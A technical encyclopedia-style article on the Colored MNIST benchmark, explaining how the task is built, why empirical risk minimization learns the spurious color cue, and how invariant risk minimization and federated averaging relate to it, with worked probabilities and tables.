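# Colored MNIST: a benchmark for spurious correlation and invariant learning, and its federated versions

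## Spurious correlations, environments and clients

Colored MNIST is a small image-classification task for testing whether a learning method can ignore a misleading clue. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They colored handwritten digits red or green so that color predicts the label better than shape does in training, but the correlation between color and label is reversed at test time. Researchers use the task to compare methods that try to learn only relationships that hold across several sources of data. They have also adapted it for federated learning, where many devices or institutions train one model together without handing over their data.

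### MNIST and average error

The digits come from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grayscale images of single handwritten digits from 0 to 9, each 28 by 28 pixels. Burges, Cortes and LeCun assembled it in the early 1990s from samples gathered by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In NIST's original split, about 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and 500 high school students wrote the test digits, which were substantially harder to classify. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) recounts that the makers of MNIST wanted training and test sets that resembled each other, so they divided the students equally between the two sets and filled the rest of each with Census employees' digits. MNIST has 60,000 training images and a public test set of 10,000, and no writer has digits in both.

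*Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) gives the best test accuracy on MNIST as 99.87% and calls the problem effectively solved. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that MNIST is widely considered too easy for current research. This is an advantage for Colored MNIST, because if a model does badly on the colored digits, hard-to-read handwriting is probably not the reason.

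A classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a label. Training adjusts the function's parameters using labeled examples, and testing measures how often its labels are correct on examples not used in training. Each set of examples comes from a distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of image and label. Most learning algorithms depend on the assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution. This assumption is roughly true for MNIST because people deliberately constructed the dataset that way.

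The standard way to train is empirical risk minimization (ERM). A loss function $\ell$ scores how wrong each prediction is, and ERM picks the classifier $f$ with the smallest average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

This formula doesn't include where each example came from. If the data come from five hospitals, ERM pools them and minimizes the average loss, using whatever correlations reduce it.

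### Cows, camels and shuffled data

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment in which a neural network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pastures and most of the camel pictures show deserts, so the network can reduce its training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. The example draws on *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which used photographs from twenty fixed wildlife cameras to measure how well recognition carries over to new places. One illustration in that paper shows a cow with the machine-generated labels "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. It is impossible to tell from that picture alone which part of the scene led to the "cow" label.

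The grass is a spurious clue, but it looks reliable in the training data. Comparing sources reveals the problem. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength differs, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same.

If the two sets are shuffled together and each country supplied the same number of cows, 85% of the cows in the combined set stand on grass. A learner that sees only this set cannot tell whether the rate varies between 80% and 90% or is 85% everywhere, so it has lost the only evidence against relying on grass. Arjovsky and colleagues say this happened with MNIST itself. Its makers mixed the writers, which brought the training and test distributions closer together but discarded the information about what stays stable from writer to writer.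 (Bottou, a co-author, also helped to recover the writers' identities in *Cold Case*.) Arjovsky and colleagues advise keeping data from different sources separate.

Each such source is an environment, meaning a set of data with its own distribution, which might correspond to a place, a time, a measuring instrument or an experimental condition. A spurious feature is a property of the input whose relation to the label changes between environments, while an invariant feature has the same relation to the label in all of them. A spurious feature may predict the label better than anything else in the training data, so "spurious" here doesn't mean weak or accidental. Not every split of the data produces useful environments. Two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't help distinguish spurious features from invariant ones, and splitting on an arbitrary variable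 can create differences that destroy the invariance one is looking for.

A small numerical case from the same paper makes the definitions concrete. A cause $X_1$ produces the target $Y$, and $Y$ in turn produces $X_2$:

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal N(0,1).$$

The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives $X_1$ a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. So $X_1$ is an invariant feature and $X_2$ is a spurious one.

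ERM on an equal mix of the two environments gives $X_2$ a weight of 15/16 and $X_1$ a weight of 1/16. These weights minimize the training error, with a mean squared error of about 0.94, against 15 for the best rule that uses $X_1$ alone. But in a new environment where someone holds $X_2$ fixed at one million, ERM's predictions are off by more than 900,000, while the rule that uses $X_1$ alone is as accurate as before. A method that considers only training error will never select that rule, because its training error is much larger.

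### Invariant prediction

An invariant predictor is built on features for which the same prediction rule is best in every environment. For the usual loss functions, this means that inputs with the same feature value must have the same average label in each environment. A rule that ignores its input can also be invariant, so the features must also predict the label well for the predictor to be useful.

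The idea comes from work on causal inference. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) start from a known property of causal models. Given the values of all its direct causes, a target keeps the same distribution under interventions on other variables, as long as no one intervenes on the target itself. They use this property to find causes. Their method tests whether each subset of the measured variables predicts the target in the same way in every environment, with the same coefficients and the same error distribution. It keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

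One of their examples uses gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the experiments with interventions than in plain observation, so the empty set of predictors fails the test. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference between the two kinds of data is no longer significant, so the second gene passes as a plausible cause. If the environments are all alike, so many subsets pass that they may have no variable in common. The method is designed to return an empty set in that case rather than a false cause.

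Peters and colleagues work mostly with linear models and mostly assume that no hidden variable influences the target. Arjovsky and colleagues add two objections that matter for images. The number of subsets doubles with each extra variable, so a 784-pixel MNIST image would have $2^{784}$ of them. Even with unlimited computing time, pixels would be the wrong variables to search over, because a single pixel doesn't cause anything of interest; the causal relations hold between the objects depicted. In the numerical case above, a test for equal error distributions would also reject $X_1$, the correct answer, because the noise in $Y$ differs between the two environments. Invariant risk minimization therefore learns a representation of the input on which one classifier is optimal in all training environments, instead of searching over given variables.

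### Clients as environments

Federated learning keeps the sources separate for a different reason, privacy. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) considered phones, which hold photographs and typed messages that their owners may not want to upload. Each participant, or client, keeps its data and exchanges only model parameters with a central server. One round of their algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), works as follows.

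1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ splits its own $n_k$ examples into small batches and makes one or more passes over them, adjusting the parameters after every batch.
3. The client sends its new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$ back to the server. The examples stay where they are.
4. The server averages what it has received, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples, and the result $w_{t+1}$ opens the next round.

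McMahan and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of two MNIST models gave a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters. When both had started from the same parameters, the average had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. FedAvg starts the clients' models from the same parameters in every round.

What the procedure is meant to minimize is an old acquaintance. If $F_k(w)$ is the average loss on client $k$, and $n$ is the number of examples on all $K$ clients together, the objective is

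$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; w).$$

The right-hand side is the ERM objective. FedAvg never pools the clients' data, but it trains toward the model that would perform best on the pooled data, so it favors correlations that lower the average loss across clients just as ERM does.

Clients closely resemble environments. McMahan and colleagues stress that the data on one person's phone is not representative of everyone's data. In *FL Games*, Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) propose treating each client as an environment, and give the example of hospitals that collect mammograms. Scanners, patient populations and disease prevalence differ between hospitals, and each hospital's data may contain correlations found nowhere else, while the features that indicate microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits in the breast) are the same everywhere.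 In such a system the data is already separated by source, so nobody has to be persuaded not to shuffle it.

Clients can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with spurious features. For their hardest MNIST test, McMahan and colleagues sorted the training images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so that most clients saw only two digits. FedAvg still reached 99% test accuracy, but with one typical setting it took 229 rounds, against 20 when they dealt the images out at random. The link between a digit's shape and its label was the same on every client, and the test images resembled those of all the clients taken together, so the pooled average loss was still the right thing to minimize. It would be the wrong thing to minimize if the images on every client had a misleading color.

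### Earlier colored digits

Kim, Kim and colleagues colored MNIST before Arjovsky and colleagues did, in *Learning Not to Learn* (2018). They chose ten distinct colors and assigned one to each digit. They drew each training image's color from a normal distribution around its digit's color, and varied the variance from 0.02 to 0.05, with a larger variance making color a less reliable guide to the digit. They gave each test image one of the ten base colors at random, so that color carried no information about the digit. An ordinary network's errors depended on the color. For instance, the digits 1 and 3 had very similar shades of blue-green in training, and the network made similar mistakes on test images in those two shades. Their method trains a second network to guess the color from the first network's internal features, and penalizes features that make the guess possible. A network trained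 this way did about as well as one that saw only grayscale images.

*REPAIR* (Li and Vasconcelos, 2019), posted in April 2019, describes a similar dataset, again with a separate color distribution for each of the ten digits. It measures the bias of the data as the share of uncertainty about the label that knowing the color removes. A small convolutional network scored very well at high levels of bias on test digits colored like the training set, but its accuracy on the original grayscale digits dropped close to 10%, the level of random guessing. Li and Vasconcelos note that more training data of the same kind could not have helped, because the bias came from how the data was produced. They reweight the examples so that color predicts the label less well.

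Neither paper describes deliberate label noise, which may be the most important difference from the task of Arjovsky and colleagues, who flip a quarter of the labels. When the labels are clean, a model that uses shape can classify the training set almost perfectly, so a model that relies on color does so because color is easier to learn. In the task with flipped labels, color also predicts the training labels more accurately than shape does, so a model has to give up training accuracy to ignore it.

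The test sets also differ. A model that uses only color scores about chance when the test colors are random or absent, and below chance when the correlation is reversed. Both earlier methods need someone to specify color as the bias to remove. Arjovsky and colleagues instead give the learner two training environments in which color is reliable to different degrees, and the learner must infer which feature is unreliable. All three papers call their data Colored MNIST, so accuracies published under that name are not always comparable.

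## How the 2019 task is built and why color wins

Arjovsky and colleagues build Colored MNIST by giving each MNIST image a new binary label and one of two colors. The dataset has two training environments and one test environment, which differ only in how often the color disagrees with the label. Given the probabilities used to assign labels and colors, we can work out before training what a learner that minimizes training error should do.

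### From digit to colored image

Every image goes through four steps.

1. The digit sets a preliminary label $\tilde y$, which is 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. The preliminary label flips with probability 0.25. The result is the final label $y$, which the learner has to predict.
3. A color bit $z$ starts as a copy of $y$ and flips with probability $p_e$. This color-flip probability is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
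4. The image becomes red if $z=1$ and green if $z=0$.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) uses a compact notation for this kind of construction. Let $N$ be a random bit that equals 1 with probability 0.25, and $N_e$ one that equals 1 with probability $p_e$. The symbol $\oplus$ ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Then

$$y = \tilde y \oplus N, \qquad z = y \oplus N_e .$$

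A handwritten 7 in the first training environment has a preliminary label of 1. Its final label stays 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise flips to 0, but the handwriting looks the same in both cases. The 7 is red with probability 0.8 if its final label is 1, and green with probability 0.8 if its final label is 0.

The color depends on the final label, including its errors, so it matches the digit's own class less often. In the first environment, the color matches the final label on 80% of images but the digit's own class on only $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 65\%$. In the second environment, the figures are 90% and 70%. The training images therefore include many red 2s and green 8s. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which swaps the two colors, describes green digits in the first environment as having an 80% chance of belonging to class 1, "digits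 5-9". That is right for the final label, but only about 65% of those green digits are really 5 or higher.

Descriptions of the task also use "correlation" loosely. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) lists the correlation between color and label as 0.8 and 0.9 in training and 0.1 at test, but these are rates of agreement. When both classes are equally common, the correlation coefficient is $1-2p_e$, where $p_e$ is the rate at which color and label disagree. This gives 0.6 and 0.8 in training and −0.8 at test. The coefficient for shape is 0.5 in all three environments. Color therefore still predicts the label strongly at test, but in the opposite direction from training. The test environment has the same distribution as the second training environment with red and green exchanged, because $p_e$ is 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other.

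### Image sizes and sample counts

The paper's description of the task omits image sizes and sample counts, but the released code gives both. The code loads MNIST's 60,000 training images and keeps the last 10,000 for the test environment. It shuffles the other 50,000 and assigns them alternately to two training environments of 25,000 each. The environments share no images, and the code never loads MNIST's official test set.

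The code then drops every second row and column, which shrinks the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 14 by 14. It stacks two copies of each image as two color channels and sets one channel to zero. A network therefore receives $2 \times 14 \times 14 = 392$ numbers. Half of them are always zero, and the color determines which half, so the color is very easy to detect. For the grayscale oracle, the code adds the two channels, which leaves 196 numbers and removes the color.

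Some later papers give different image counts, sometimes for what they present as the same task. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes its data as the "exact same environment" but lists 30,000 images for each training environment and 10,000 for the test, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) gives the same counts. Two training environments of that size use up the whole MNIST training file, so the test images would have to come from the official test set. Gupta and colleagues do use that set, with 28 by 28 pixel images. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) also has 30,000 full-size images per training environment, but it classifies digits as even or odd instead of low or high. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) and *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) keep the original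 count of 25,000, though the former adds a third color channel that is always zero.

Label conventions also vary. The released code gives label 1 to the digits below 5, the opposite of the paper's text. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) also gives them label 1, and pairs that label with red. Renaming the classes or the colors doesn't change the task. Image size and sample count could shift a measured score a little, since they affect how well a network learns to recognize the digits and how many wrong labels it has to memorize. They don't affect the calculations below, which depend only on the two flip probabilities.

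### What four simple rules would score

A rule that reads the digit's class from its shape without error, and predicts the label from that alone, is right whenever the label was not flipped, which is 75% of the time in every environment. A rule that predicts 1 for red and 0 for green is right whenever the color was not flipped. Its accuracy is 80% in the first training environment and 90% in the second, or 85% when the two are pooled in equal parts, but only 10% at test.

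| Rule | Training, $p_e=0.2$ | Training, $p_e=0.1$ | Pooled training | Test, $p_e=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Color | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Reversed color | 20% | 10% | 15% | 90% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No real network classifies every digit correctly, but these errors reduce accuracy only slightly. If a network gets the digit's class wrong on a fraction $r$ of the images, its accuracy from shape falls to $0.75 - 0.5r$, because a wrong prediction still matches the label when the label was flipped. Misclassifying 2% of the digits lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

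The usual 75% ceiling on test accuracy holds for a classifier that goes by shape, but not for every possible rule. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* gives it as the most that even an oracle can achieve, and Arjovsky and colleagues give it for the best invariant model. The rule in the reversed-color row, which reads green as 1 and red as 0, would get 90% at test. Nobody would arrive at that rule by minimizing training error, since it scores 15% in training. Still, a test accuracy clearly above 75% would be a reason for suspicion, because it would mean that the model had somehow picked up the reversed color.

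A model can also follow color on a random fraction $q$ of the images and shape on the rest. Its accuracy is then $75 + 10q$ percent on the pooled training data and $75 - 65q$ percent at test. At $q = 0.5$, that gives 80% and 42.5%. Each point of training accuracy gained this way lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points.

### When shape and color disagree

Each of the four rules uses at most one clue, but ERM can combine shape and color. To see what ERM would learn, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces each image to two bits. The first represents the digit's class and differs from the label with probability 0.25. The second represents the color and differs from the label with probability $p_e$. Given the label, the two errors are independent. The real task generates the digit first and the label second, but the joint probabilities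 are the same when the two classes are equally common, as they very nearly are in MNIST.

On the pooled data the color bit is wrong 15% of the time on average. When shape and color both point to the same label, the probability that this label is correct is

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.85}{0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.6375}{0.675} \approx 94.4\%.$$

When they point to different labels, the probability that color is right is

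$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.85}{0.25 \times 0.85 + 0.75 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.2125}{0.325} \approx 65.4\%.$$

The table shows all four pairings.

| Shape points to | Color points to | Share of pooled images | Probability that the label is 1 | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33.75% | 94.4% | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 16.25% | 65.4% | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 16.25% | 34.6% | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 33.75% | 5.6% | 0 |

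The best prediction matches the color in every row, and shape affects only how confident the predictor should be. The best predictor therefore has exactly the accuracy of the color rule, 85% on the pooled training data and 10% at test, even though it makes full use of the digit. So a very low test score is no evidence that a network failed to learn shape, because the network may read the digits perfectly and still follow color whenever the two disagree.

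The same calculation is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of label 1 divided by the probability of label 0. Independent clues add up on this scale:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = \pm\log\frac{0.75}{0.25} \;\pm\; \log\frac{0.85}{0.15} = \pm 1.10 \pm 1.73 .$$

The first sign is plus when shape indicates label 1, and the second is plus when color does. Since 1.73 is larger than 1.10, color always decides the sign of the sum. Computing the weights separately for each environment gives shape, the invariant feature, a weight of 1.10 every time. Color, the spurious feature, gets 1.39 in the first training environment, 2.20 in the second and −2.20 at test.

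The pooled predictor's confidence is also badly misleading at test time. It is most confident when shape and color indicate the same label, which happens on 30% of the test images, and it is wrong on three out of four of those. On the other 70%, it follows color and is wrong about 96% of the time.

Kamath and colleagues also measure the damage as a squared loss, defined as half the squared difference between the prediction and a label of −1 or 1. The best predictor that uses only shape has a loss of 0.375 in every environment, and one that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5. The best pooled predictor does worse than both at test, with a loss of 0.985, but its training loss averages about 0.22, so ERM favors it.

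These are population figures, so they describe a learner that has unlimited data and finds the best solution. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* likewise states that ERM will rely on color at this level of label noise even with infinite data. More images from the two training environments would only make ERM's estimate of the wrong predictor more precise.

### Why a quarter of the labels are wrong

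With clean labels, an ideal ERM learner would gain nothing from using color, however strongly it correlated with the label, because shape alone would predict every label. Arjovsky and colleagues call this the realizable case, where some predictor available to the learner has zero error, and discuss it in a dialogue between two fictional students at the end of their paper. The best invariant predictor then has zero error in all environments, so driving the training error to zero is a reasonable way to look for it. A real network may still rely on color, as happened with the earlier colored digits, but the training objective doesn't favor color.

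How much label noise does it take before the objective favors color? Write $\eta$ for the label noise and $\bar p$ for the average color-flip probability over the pooled training images. Shape and color disagree in two ways. Either the label flipped and the color did not, which has probability $\eta(1-\bar p)$ and makes color right, or the color flipped and the label did not, which has probability $(1-\eta)\bar p$ and makes shape right. Color is the better guide when

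$$\eta(1-\bar p) > (1-\eta)\,\bar p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \bar p < \eta .$$

In the 2019 task, $\bar p$ is 0.15 and $\eta$ is 0.25, so color wins. Gupta and colleagues state the same condition in terms of agreement, requiring that color match the label more often, on average, than shape does.

If the label noise $\eta$ were 0.05, color would be right only 23% of the time when it disagreed with shape, so the best pooled predictor would follow shape. Consistent with this, ERM learned shape when *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* lowered the noise. Color would still affect the best predictor's confidence. The predictor would give the label indicated by shape a probability of 99% when color agreed and 77% when it didn't. Color has no effect only when the noise is exactly zero, so a model can have the right test accuracy and still have a loss that depends on color.

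Color can be the stronger clue even when its association with the label is reversed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) notes that color is more closely tied to the label than the digit is whenever the color-flip probability is below 0.25 or above 0.75. Between those values, shape is the better single clue. In the 2019 task, the two training environments fall below 0.25 and the test environment falls above 0.75, so a learner that looks for the most informative feature will find color in all three.

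The condition involves only the average of the two training probabilities, so an ideal ERM learner would end up with the same predictor if they were 0.05 and 0.25 instead of 0.1 and 0.2. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* describes the task with three numbers: the label noise $\eta$ (0.25 in the original task), the average color-flip probability $\beta$ (0.15) and the gap $\delta$ between the two training environments (0.1). ERM's solution depends only on $\eta$ and $\beta$, but the gap is the only sign in the training data that color is unreliable.

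### Color as an effect of the label

A causal graph shows which variables produce which others. In the graph for Colored MNIST, the digit's shape produces the label and the label produces the color, with noise added at each step. Shape and color together produce the image. The environment affects only the step from label to color. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* therefore calls shape the causal feature and color the anti-causal one. The numerical example with $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$ has the same chain, and there the effect $X_2$ got most of the weight because it carried information about the noise in $Y$.

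Color carries the same kind of information here. Nobody can tell from the shape of a 7 whether its label flipped, because the flip happened at random after the digit was written. The color, however, is a copy of the label made after the flip. Combining the two equations for $y$ and $z$ gives

$$\tilde y \oplus z = N \oplus N_e .$$

Shape and color disagree exactly when one of the two flips happened and the other did not. On the pooled data, a label flip alone has probability 0.2125 and a color flip alone has probability 0.1125. When a learner sees a green 7, the label is therefore almost twice as likely to have been flipped as the color, which gives the 65.4% from before. Arjovsky and colleagues make the general point when they set up their main theorem, explaining that a regression on all the inputs uses the unstable variable because that variable gives extra information about the noise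 in the target.

For color to win, the label must be noisy and the color must be generated from the label after the noise is added. If the color were instead generated from the preliminary label $\tilde y$, with the same flip probabilities, it would be a noisy copy of information the learner can already get from the digit's shape. It would match the final label on only $0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.15 = 67.5\%$ of the pooled images. It would also add no information about the label once the shape is known, so an ideal ERM learner would ignore it.

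It is less clear whether real data look like this. In the same dialogue, one student argues that most image classification is different because people produce the labels by looking at the pixels. If they label consistently, the relation between pixels and labels is nearly deterministic and stable, and ERM has a good chance of succeeding. The other student gives the example of an X-ray labeled with the result of a tumor biopsy on the same patient. That label doesn't come from the image, so a clue in the image may carry information about the label that the visible disease does not. This case seems closer to Colored MNIST, while ordinary photographs with careful labels are closer to the version without label noise, where an ideal learner has no use for the spurious clue.

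### Predicting the test score from the training environments

The two training environments contain enough information to predict how any fixed rule will do at test. An environment with color-flip probability $p$ is a mixture of two simpler ones. In one of them the color always matches the label, and in the other it never does:

$$P_p = (1-p)\,P_{\text{match}} + p\,P_{\text{mismatch}} .$$

The distribution changes along a straight line as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, so two points on the line determine all the others. To reach $p = 0.9$ from 0.2 and 0.1, one needs weights $a$ and $b$ with $a + b = 1$ and $0.2a + 0.1b = 0.9$. The solution is $a = 8$ and $b = -7$:

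$$P_{0.9} = 8\,P_{0.2} - 7\,P_{0.1} .$$

The images on which shape and color are both right provide a check. They make up 60% of the first training environment and 67.5% of the second, and $8 \times 60 - 7 \times 67.5 = 7.5$. At test, shape is right 75% of the time and color 10% of the time, so both are right on 7.5% of images, which matches.

A rule's expected accuracy is a sum over the possible images and labels, each weighted by its probability, so the same weights apply to it. If $A(p)$ is the accuracy of a fixed rule in an environment with color-flip probability $p$, then

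$$A(0.9) = 8A(0.2) - 7A(0.1) = A(0.2) - 7\,\big[A(0.1) - A(0.2)\big].$$

For the color rule, the equation gives $8 \times 80 - 7 \times 90 = 10\%$, as it should. By the second form of the equation, each point by which a rule is more accurate in the second training environment than in the first puts its test accuracy another seven points below its accuracy in the first. The largest possible gap between the two training environments is ten points, which the color rule reaches. A model with 78% accuracy in the first environment and 81% in the second may seem to barely depend on color, but its expected test accuracy is 57%.

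The identity holds for any loss that is averaged over examples. The pooled predictor of Kamath and colleagues has a squared loss of about 0.269 in the first environment and 0.167 in the second, and the weights 8 and −7 combine these into the test loss of 0.985. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* builds a training method on this linearity and notes that negative weights can produce "distributions" with negative probabilities, which describe no possible data. The two training environments of Colored MNIST give a valid distribution for any target $p$ between 0 and 1, so the test environment is valid even though it lies far outside the range of the training ones.

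The weights get larger in magnitude as the gap between the training environments shrinks. With the average still at 0.15, probabilities of 0.175 and 0.125 would give weights of 15.5 and −14.5, while 0.3 and 0 would give 3 and −2. When the environments are closer, the observed difference between them is smaller, and each point of it has a larger effect.

The identity is not a practical training objective, because choosing its weights requires knowing the test probability in advance. With those weights, a learner that maximized $8A(0.2) - 7A(0.1)$ would arrive at the reversed-color rule, which is the best rule for the test environment. Without them, a learner can reasonably aim for equal accuracy in the two training environments, since a rule with no gap between them has the same accuracy for every value of $p$. Guessing also has no gap, so the learner must aim for high accuracy too. Among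 the rules based on shape and color that have no gap, the shape rule is the most accurate, at 75%.

The identity also assumes that the rule was fixed before the images used to measure its accuracy were drawn, so it can't be applied to accuracy on the training images. The code draws each image's label and color once, before training starts, so a large network can memorize the wrong labels. A network that memorized all 50,000 images would score 100% in both environments, and the formula would wrongly predict 100% at test. ERM memorized some labels in the original experiment too, where its training accuracy of 87.4% was above 85%, the highest expected accuracy of any rule on fresh images from the pooled environments.

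Using the identity in practice would require holding back some images from each training environment, which the original code doesn't do. Even then, the large weights magnify chance variation. With 5,000 held-out images from each environment and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about 0.6 points for each measurement and about 6.5 points for the predicted test accuracy.

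## Invariant risk minimization and the first result, 2019

The best weight for color differs between the two training environments, but the best weight for shape is the same in both. Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimization (IRM) turns this difference into a constraint on training. In its first trial on Colored MNIST, IRM reached 67% test accuracy, compared with 17% for empirical risk minimization (ERM).

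### One classifier for every environment

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Write $R^e$ for the average loss, or risk, in environment $e$. IRM accepts a representation only if one classifier on top of it is the best possible in every training environment at once. Among the acceptable pairs, it picks the one with the lowest total risk:

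$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e .$$

A representation that keeps only color fails this test. One that keeps only shape passes, but so does one that discards everything, which is why the objective also minimizes the total risk.

Solving this problem directly takes a lot of computation. Each constraint contains its own minimization, so checking one candidate $\Phi$ means finding the best classifier for every environment, and $\Phi$ changes at every training step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive a practical version, IRMv1, that ordinary gradient descent can optimize.

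### From the constraint to IRMv1

"Invariant Risk Minimization" first replaces the constraint with a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment. With $\lambda=0$ the method is ERM, and a very large $\lambda$ approximates the original constraint.

The squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for the environment is an obvious penalty, but it behaves badly even in the small example where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. Suppose the representation outputs $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and $w$ uses only $X_1$. The correct value of $c$ is 0. For any other $c$, however small, the best classifier can recover $X_2$ by dividing by $c$. With $\sigma^2=10$, the penalty is 0 at $c=0$ and about $0.83\,(1+1/c^2)$ everywhere else, so gradient descent would push $c$ away from zero.

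The trouble comes from a matrix inverse in the formula for the best least-squares classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues undo the inversion and measure how badly $w$ violates the equations that the best classifier has to satisfy:

$$\big\|\,\mathbb E_e[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w-\mathbb E_e[\Phi Y]\,\big\|^2 .$$

In the same example this equals $100c^2$, which is smooth and has its minimum at the right answer.

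A second problem is that $\Phi$ and $w$ multiply each other, so a learner could shrink the penalty without changing its predictions. For example, halving $\Phi$ and doubling $w$ cuts the penalty to a quarter. Fixing $w$ prevents this and restricts the learner little, because $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change to $w$. For linear predictors, the paper proves that the fixed scalar $w=1.0$ is enough. $\Phi$ then outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is used only to test whether scaling all predictions slightly up or down would lower the risk.

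For the squared loss, the violation of those equations is the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$, up to a constant factor. This gradient also exists for other losses, which gives the general form:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]. \qquad\text{(IRMv1)}$$

IRM requires that no other classifier on top of $\Phi$ do better in any environment, while the simplified version, IRMv1, checks only whether rescaling would help. The paper acknowledges that a non-invariant predictor can therefore have a penalty of zero, and leaves open whether the prediction loss would always rule out such predictors. Kamath and colleagues later built cases where it doesn't. The objective is also non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts.

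The paper's main theorem does not cover the Colored MNIST experiment either. It applies to linear representations and requires more training environments as the number of inputs grows. With the 392 inputs used here, a linear representation of rank one would require more than 783 environments. The experiment has two, and its network is nonlinear. The authors suggest that two are often enough in practice, but they could not prove a nonlinear version of the theorem.

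### Color and shape under the logistic loss

On Colored MNIST, the network outputs one number $h$ per image, the logit, which is the log-odds it assigns to label 1. The corresponding probability is $s(h)=1/(1+e^{-h})$, and the logistic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Multiplying $h$ by $w$ and differentiating at $w=1$ gives

$$\frac{\partial R^e}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}=\mathbb E_e\big[(s(h)-y)\,h\big].$$

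Now take a rule that outputs $+a$ for red and $-a$ for green. Color matches the label with probability $1-p_e$, so the gradient becomes

$$a\,\big[s(a)-(1-p_e)\big].$$

This is zero if $a=0$, or if the rule is calibrated, meaning that its confidence $s(a)$ equals its accuracy $1-p_e$. Color is right 80% of the time in the first training environment, so calibration requires $a=\ln 4\approx1.39$. In the second, color is right 90% of the time, so calibration requires $a=\ln 9\approx2.20$. No nonzero $a$ gives zero in both. A shape rule with logit $\pm b$ is right 75% of the time in every environment, so $b=\ln 3\approx1.10$ gives a zero gradient in both training environments.

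The table applies the formula to several rules. The last two columns average over the two training environments.

| Rule | Logit | Gradient, $p_e=0.2$ | Gradient, $p_e=0.1$ | Squared gradient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color, calibrated in the first environment | ±1.39 | 0 | −0.139 | 0.0096 | 0.431 |
| Color, calibrated in the second environment | ±2.20 | 0.220 | 0 | 0.0241 | 0.435 |
| Color, calibrated on the pooled data | ±1.73 | 0.087 | −0.087 | 0.0075 | 0.423 |
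| Shape and color, best on the pooled data | ±1.10 ± 1.73 | 0.058 | −0.058 | 0.0033 | 0.354 |
| Shape | ±1.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.562 |
| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

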